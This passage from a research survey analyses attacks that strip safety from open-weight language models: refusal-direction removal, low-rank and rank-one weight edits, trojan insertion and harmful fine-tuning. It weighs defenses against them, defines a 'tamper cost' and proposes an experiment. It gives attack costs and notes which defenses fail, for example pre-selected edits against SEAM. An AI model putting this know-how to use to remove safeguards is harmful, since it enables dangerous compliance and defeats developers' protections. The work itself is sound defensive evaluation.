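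The benchmark also leaves out pruning, which Wei and colleagues used to remove refusals, and other changes that can weaken safety, such as merging or compressing models. All five defended versions start from Llama 3 8B, a 2024 model, so a defense that failed there might work better on another model. Hossain and colleagues study only defenses based on refusal, so their results don't cover models that never learned the hazardous knowledge.

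## Comparing the cases: how to measure the cost of tampering

The cases so far differ in what the attacker changes and what the attack requires, so we can't compare them by attack success rate alone. The table summarizes all nine.

| Case | What is compact | What the edit does | What the attacker needs | What resists it | What still works |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removing refusal | One direction in the residual stream | Stops every matrix from writing along that direction | About 250 requests and, for 70 billion parameters, less than $5 of computation | A long safety prompt, partly | Deleting the prompt |
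| Refusal in newer models | One or several directions, depending on the model | Deletes more directions, or fits a low-rank change without looking for any | An automated search of 18 to 81 minutes on one GPU | Some models, against some methods | A different removal tool, or a public stripped copy |
| Changing a fact | The link between a subject and a property | Adds a rank-one matrix to one layer | One example of the new fact, plus gradients | Little prevents it, but comparison with the original weights reveals it | Editing almost any layer |
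| Inserting a trojan | The link between a trigger and a response | Changes a few matrices, sometimes only a few thousand numbers | 15 examples, or about $2 for a language model that tests its own edits | Some newer models, against one method; a signed digest reveals changes | Editing the last block, or poisoned fine-tuning |
| Refusal trained to survive lost directions | Possibly the adapter that adds the backups | Deletes a newly found direction | A new search on the defended model | The backups, in most tests | Prefilling, in one model; fine-tuning is untested |
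| Varied refusal wording | The repeated openings of ordinary refusals | Deletes one direction | A few hundred requests | Varied openings, or refusals that explain first | Unknown; stronger edits are untested |
| Hidden or false directions | Possibly one real refusal direction | Deletes a direction, then estimates it again | 15 to 20 minutes on one GPU | Decoys, against a single estimate | Repeated estimates, and fine-tuning |
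| Defenses against fine-tuning | Refusal, which still depends on a direction | Deletes a direction from one layer | Up to 96 trial edits | TAR, partly; missing knowledge | Deleting the direction from SEAM models; supplying the knowledge |
| Broad test of 21 models | The set of examples that undoes refusal | Fine-tunes the model | 1,350 harmful examples and 40 trial runs | TAR, slightly, with a large loss of accuracy | Fine-tuning, in every model |

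Each defense in the table weakens at least one attack, but another attack either still works or is untested. A low success rate for one attack is weak evidence that a model is hard to tamper with, because the difficulty depends on whichever working attack needs the fewest resources.

### Defining tamper cost

Let A be the set of all possible attacks on a released model. An attack a costs c(a), produces a level of harmful compliance H(a), and destroys a share L(a) of the model's capability. The tamper cost is

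C(t, e) = min { c(a) : a in A, H(a) ≥ t, L(a) ≤ e }

The cost of tampering is the least an attacker must spend to raise the model's harmful compliance to a level t while losing no more than a share e of its capability. TamperBench, for example, sets e at 10%.

As an invented example, suppose deleting directions costs $5, an optimized low-rank edit costs $10, fine-tuning costs $50, and all three reach t. The tamper cost is the lowest of these, $5. If a defense raises the cost of deletion to $500, the tamper cost rises only to $10, because the attacker switches to the optimized edit. Redundancy helps only if it raises the cost of the cheapest attack that reaches t.

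Kuo and colleagues found a similar effect in success rates. Abliteration-resistant tuning cut the success rate of direction removal from 99% to 65%, but fine-tuning still succeeded 77% of the time, so the success rate for an attacker who can use either method fell by 22 percentage points rather than 34. Adding TAR lowered the success rate of the better attack to 67%, because the combination defended against both kinds of attack.

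A successful attack sets an upper limit on the tamper cost, but a failed one sets no lower limit, because nobody can try every attack in A. For example, Hadetskyi and colleagues tried to remove only Mistral Large's refusals of hacking requests and failed, but other tools can remove its refusals on every subject. The tamper cost may therefore also depend on how narrow a change the attacker wants. Young gives a similar caution about the comparison of older and newer models, which measured the refusals left after 100 search trials, not how hard removing them would be for an attacker with a larger budget.

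The resources needed for tampering are also hard to combine into one figure. Restoring filtered biological knowledge took about $50 of computation, but the data cost more than $200,000 to create. An attacker who already has the data would pay only for the computation. A useful report would list computation, data and skill separately, and distinguish what an attacker needs once from what they need for every request.

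The measured loss of capability depends on the test. When Kuo and colleagues applied one edit to the TAR model, its MMLU score rose from 47.4% to 48.4%. Its score on ordinary instructions, which measures overlap with reference answers, fell from 28.9 to 21.6, a loss of about a quarter. With a 10% limit on capability loss, the edit would pass on MMLU but fail on the instruction test.

Tamper cost also depends on which model is used as the baseline. The undefended model scored 68.0% on MMLU, so the edited TAR model was 29% less accurate than the original, and all of that loss came from the defense. If the 10% limit were measured from the undefended model, no attack could meet it without also restoring much of the lost accuracy. The defense would then appear to have a very high tamper cost, mostly because it had made the model worse for everyone. Developers should report how much the defense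 degrades the model for ordinary users alongside its tamper cost.

### How the attacker's budget changes the verdict

Kuo and colleagues also measured how success changes with the number of their 96 edits to Llama 3.1 8B that an attacker tries. They chose the edits either at random or by how well they worked on separate validation requests. The table shows the share of AdvBench requests for which at least one of the chosen edits produced a harmful answer.

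| Defense and choice of edits | 1 edit | 5 edits | 10 edits | 20 edits | All 96 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEAM, random | 4% | 16% | 28% | 49% | 96% |
| SEAM, pre-selected | 84% | 95% | 96% | 96% | 96% |
| TAR, random | 13% | 35% | 44% | 52% | 68% |
| TAR, pre-selected | 30% | 47% | 52% | 55% | 68% |

One pre-selected edit has a success rate of 84% against SEAM and 30% against TAR, so TAR is the better defense against this attack. A developer who tried only one random edit would conclude that SEAM is an excellent defense, and better than TAR.

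The 4% figure mostly reflects how rare effective edits are. If four of the 96 edits worked on 96% of requests and the other 92 never worked, an edit chosen at random would succeed 4% of the time on average. An attacker would need to find only one of those four and could keep using it.

Testing only one edit, even a pre-selected one, can make a defense look much more effective than it is against an attacker who tries several. On HarmBench, the edit to SEAM that had done best on the validation requests succeeded only 8% of the time, but the top five together succeeded 90% of the time.

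The number of edits in the table doesn't include the work of pre-selecting them. If the attacker tests all 96 edits on 100 validation requests, this takes 9,600 answers, but each later request needs only one. Running all 96 edits on every request needs no preparation, but it takes more answers in total after about 100 requests.

The table also gives the number of edits needed to reach a chosen level of compliance. To reach 50%, an attacker needs one pre-selected edit against SEAM and up to ten against TAR. To reach 80%, one edit is still enough against SEAM, but even all 96 are not enough against TAR. TAR is the better defense by this measure. However, it has the capability loss described above, and its results differ between tables in the same study.

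How well fine-tuning defenses work depends on the attacker's budget in the same way. Hossain and colleagues tuned Booster to protect Qwen3 8B against a weak attack that used about 20 harmful examples. After that attack, the harmfulness score was 0.56 without the defense and 0.07 with it. After their full-strength attack, the score was still at least 0.82 with every tuned defense in the experiment. A developer who reported only one of these results would give a misleading picture.

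### Does the cost grow with the number of backups?

Suppose a model has k directions, each of which can produce refusals on its own, and an attacker can find each one with the same calculation. The attacker estimates a direction, deletes it, and repeats this with the earlier deletions in place. The cost should then grow roughly in proportion to k, though this is an argument and not an experimental result. Arditi and colleagues estimate a cost of less than $5 for a 70-billion-parameter model. At that rate, removing ten directions would cost less than $50, and removing a hundred would cost less than $500.

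Nearly all of that effort goes into finding the directions. Coalson and Hong timed the removal operation and found that deleting ten directions took about 0.01 milliseconds longer than deleting one.

The computation the defender needs grows in the same way. Coalson and Hong note that the computation for fail-closed alignment rises at most linearly with the number of training rounds. Each round uses about 10,000 examples, and each example needs a forward pass through the model and a backward pass to compute gradients. If a backward pass takes twice as much computation as a forward pass, a round takes the equivalent of about 30,000 forward passes. An attacker who estimates a direction from 256 requests needs 256 forward passes. On these assumptions, the defender uses more than a hundred times as much computation to add each backup as the attacker uses to remove it.

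A developer can afford this. Coalson and Hong estimate that using adapters, fewer rounds and a quarter of the training data could together cut the method's cost to about an eighth. When the method used a quarter of the data, prompt attacks on Gemma 2 2B succeeded 2.2% of the time, compared with 1.1% for the full method and 40.9% without it. But even at an eighth of the cost, the defender would spend about 15 times as much as the attacker.

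The attacker's work could grow much faster if the attacker had to guess which directions to delete. In a fully redundant model, deleting all but one of the directions leaves the refusal rate unchanged, so an attacker who measured only refusals would see no progress until the last deletion. Finding the right five directions among 20 candidates could take up to 15,504 tries. Estimating directions from activations avoids this problem, because the remaining backups still produce a measurable difference between harmful and harmless requests. The work therefore grows linearly only if the backups are visible in the activations.

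Experiments have tested only parts of this argument. In Winninger's experiments, Qwen3 8B answered most harmful requests only after at least three deletions. Repeated estimation defeated Muhamed and colleagues' decoys 65% of the time, in at most 20 minutes. Coalson and Hong's model kept refusing after ten directions were removed together, but they did not test it against an attacker who repeats the search. No experiment has measured how the effort needed to tamper changes as k increases.

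Muhamed and colleagues found that protecting a model against the deletion of many directions can weaken its protection against the deletion of one. When they increased the number of decoy groups from one to four, the success rate fell from 5% to 2% for an attack that deleted 16 directions, but rose from 10% to 27% for an attack that deleted one. The best design therefore depends on how many directions the defender expects the attacker to delete.

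Redundancy might increase the damage tampering does to a model's capability more than it increases the price of tampering. If each deletion costs $5 and reduces capability by 2%, removing ten directions costs only $50 but reduces capability by about 20%. An attacker who would accept at most a 10% loss would have to use another method. Removing safety neurons reduced accuracy more in fail-closed models than in the originals, which is some evidence for this effect. A comparable measurement for repeated direction removal is missing.

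An attacker using an optimized edit may not need to count refusal directions. In Young's study, the direction-based edits had ranks of one to six, while Arbitrary-Rank Ablation (ARA) used rank 50. Because ARA doesn't require finding refusal directions, a single search could produce an edit that suppresses ten of them as easily as one, if the edit's rank is high enough. Fine-tuning doesn't require the attacker to count directions either.

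If this is right, extra backups raise the tamper cost only until one of these methods has the lowest cost. ARA removed refusal from Gemma 4 31B when deleting the difference-in-means direction had failed, and ReFAT gave almost no protection against fine-tuning. Both results suggest this limit, but neither comes from a model with several backups that researchers had shown to work independently. Tampering with such a model might also require a more damaging optimized edit or more fine-tuning.

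### Compliance and competence

A tampered model can stop refusing and still give answers that are incoherent or wrong. An attacker needs answers that work, but most studies measure only whether the model refuses or how helpful its answer looks.

In *Ablating Safety*, David and Gervais (2026) measured compliance and task performance separately in three Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 3 billion parameters. After they deleted one refusal direction, unsafe compliance rose from 0.10 to 0.47, but the average score on security tasks rose only from 0.46 to 0.50.

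These figures show that compliance can rise much more than performance, but they are weak evidence of how competently the models could cause harm. The performance tasks were authorized defensive work, such as repairing vulnerable code. The models had refused only 17% of them before the edit, so removing refusals could not have helped much. Compliance rose from 3 to 14 answers out of 30 on a separate set of misuse requests, ten per model. An automatic rule counted answers that did not refuse and contained procedural language, without checking whether the procedures would work.

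The small gain in task performance may also be unreliable, because the same kind of edit lowered the security scores of all three models by 0.08 to 0.12 in an earlier pilot with fewer tasks. Training an adapter on 240 security examples worked much better, raising the average score to 0.87 with unsafe compliance of only 0.13. David and Gervais also ran the repaired code for four tasks. Deleting the direction left the pass rate at 25%, while the adapter raised it to 50%. The adapter helped by teaching the models the task, which removing refusal does not do.

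*Willing but Unable* (2026) makes the same distinction for models that write code. An unedited 14-billion-parameter model refused the requests in two test sets and produced no valid code. After the edit, at least 95% of its answers contained valid code. This increase measures compliance, because the unedited model had not tried to write code. According to Young's summary, the edited models agreed to insert vulnerabilities into programs, but their size limited how often they succeeded.

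Researchers can measure competence without asking for anything dangerous by training a model to refuse a harmless subject and then removing that refusal. *The Jailbreak Tax* (2025) did this with prompt attacks, some of which cut accuracy by up to 92%, though the best caused little or no loss. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) found that the losses from prompt attacks shrink as models become more capable, so developers shouldn't rely on tampering to make a model incompetent.

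Combining compliance and competence in one score can change which attack looks worse. Suppose one edited model answers 95% of harmful requests and gets 20% of those answers right, while another answers 60% and gets 70% right. The first gives a correct answer to 19% of requests and the second to 42%. The first would look more dangerous in a test that counted only refusals. Studies should report refusals, coherent answers and correct answers separately before combining them.

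### A proposed experiment

The following experiment is a proposal. It would test directly whether redundancy raises the tamper cost.

Researchers would start with one base model and train several versions to refuse. Some versions would go through three, six or ten rounds of cumulative direction removal, as in fail-closed alignment. A control version would get the same examples and number of training steps without directions removed, since extra training alone might strengthen refusal. Another control would have only the newest direction removed in each round. Coalson and Hong found that removing only the newest direction produces several refusal directions without making them redundant.

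All the versions would have to match in how often they refuse harmful requests and in how often they refuse harmless requests that sound alarming. Otherwise, a version might resist tampering only because it refuses more of everything. Labunets did something similar by comparing models when each first reached a 60% refusal rate. The researchers would also train every version to refuse questions with known answers about a harmless subject, so that they could measure competence after tampering.

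The attackers would know how the defense works but would not have the weights from before the refusal training. They would re-estimate directions after every deletion, search for directions by their effect on the model's answers, and try optimized edits of increasing rank. They would also remove neurons and low-rank parts of the weights, in case the backups are compact too. In a separate arm, they would fine-tune the model on 10 to 10,000 harmful examples. The researchers would record computation, data, compliance and lost capability at each stage of every attack. This would give every attack an effort curve like the one for SEAM.

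Researchers would have to repeat both the training and the attacks. Brugere and colleagues combined three training runs with three runs of most of their attacks, which helps separate luck in training from luck in the attack. Three runs may be too few to detect moderate differences. Young's repeated searches differed by a median of 9.4 percentage points, which implies a standard deviation of about 10 points per search if the results are normally distributed. With that much variation, researchers would need eight independent runs of each of two versions to reduce the standard error of the difference between them to 5 points.

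People would also need to check the automatic judges by labeling a random sample of answers without knowing which version of the model produced them. Young cites a comparison of judges with human labels, on a scale where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. Phrase matching scored 0.37, WildGuard 0.61, and fine-tuned language-model judges about 0.81. The comparison did not include edited models, whose answers may be harder to classify.

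The drawbacks for the defender would include failed training runs, lost capability and extra refusals. Testing could use the most compute. Coalson and Hong used about 5,200 GPU-hours for their whole project, of which about 6% went to training models and 80% to creating prompt attacks.

The best result for redundancy would be that the easiest successful attack takes more effort at each level of redundancy. For example, fine-tuning might need 50 harmful examples to defeat the control and 5,000 to defeat the ten-round version, with no easier attack on either. Redundancy would also have helped if attackers could still defeat the ten-round version easily, but only by destroying more capability than in the control.

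The result would count against redundancy if the attacker had to delete more directions at each level but the optimized edit or fine-tuning cost no more and did no more damage. It would also do so if the control with the same amount of training resisted tampering just as well, since the extra training would then explain the improvement. Even a steady increase in tamper cost might not matter in practice. If an attacker could remove ten working backups for $50 with almost no loss of capability, almost anyone could still afford to tamper with the model, even though redundancy had raised the cost tenfold.
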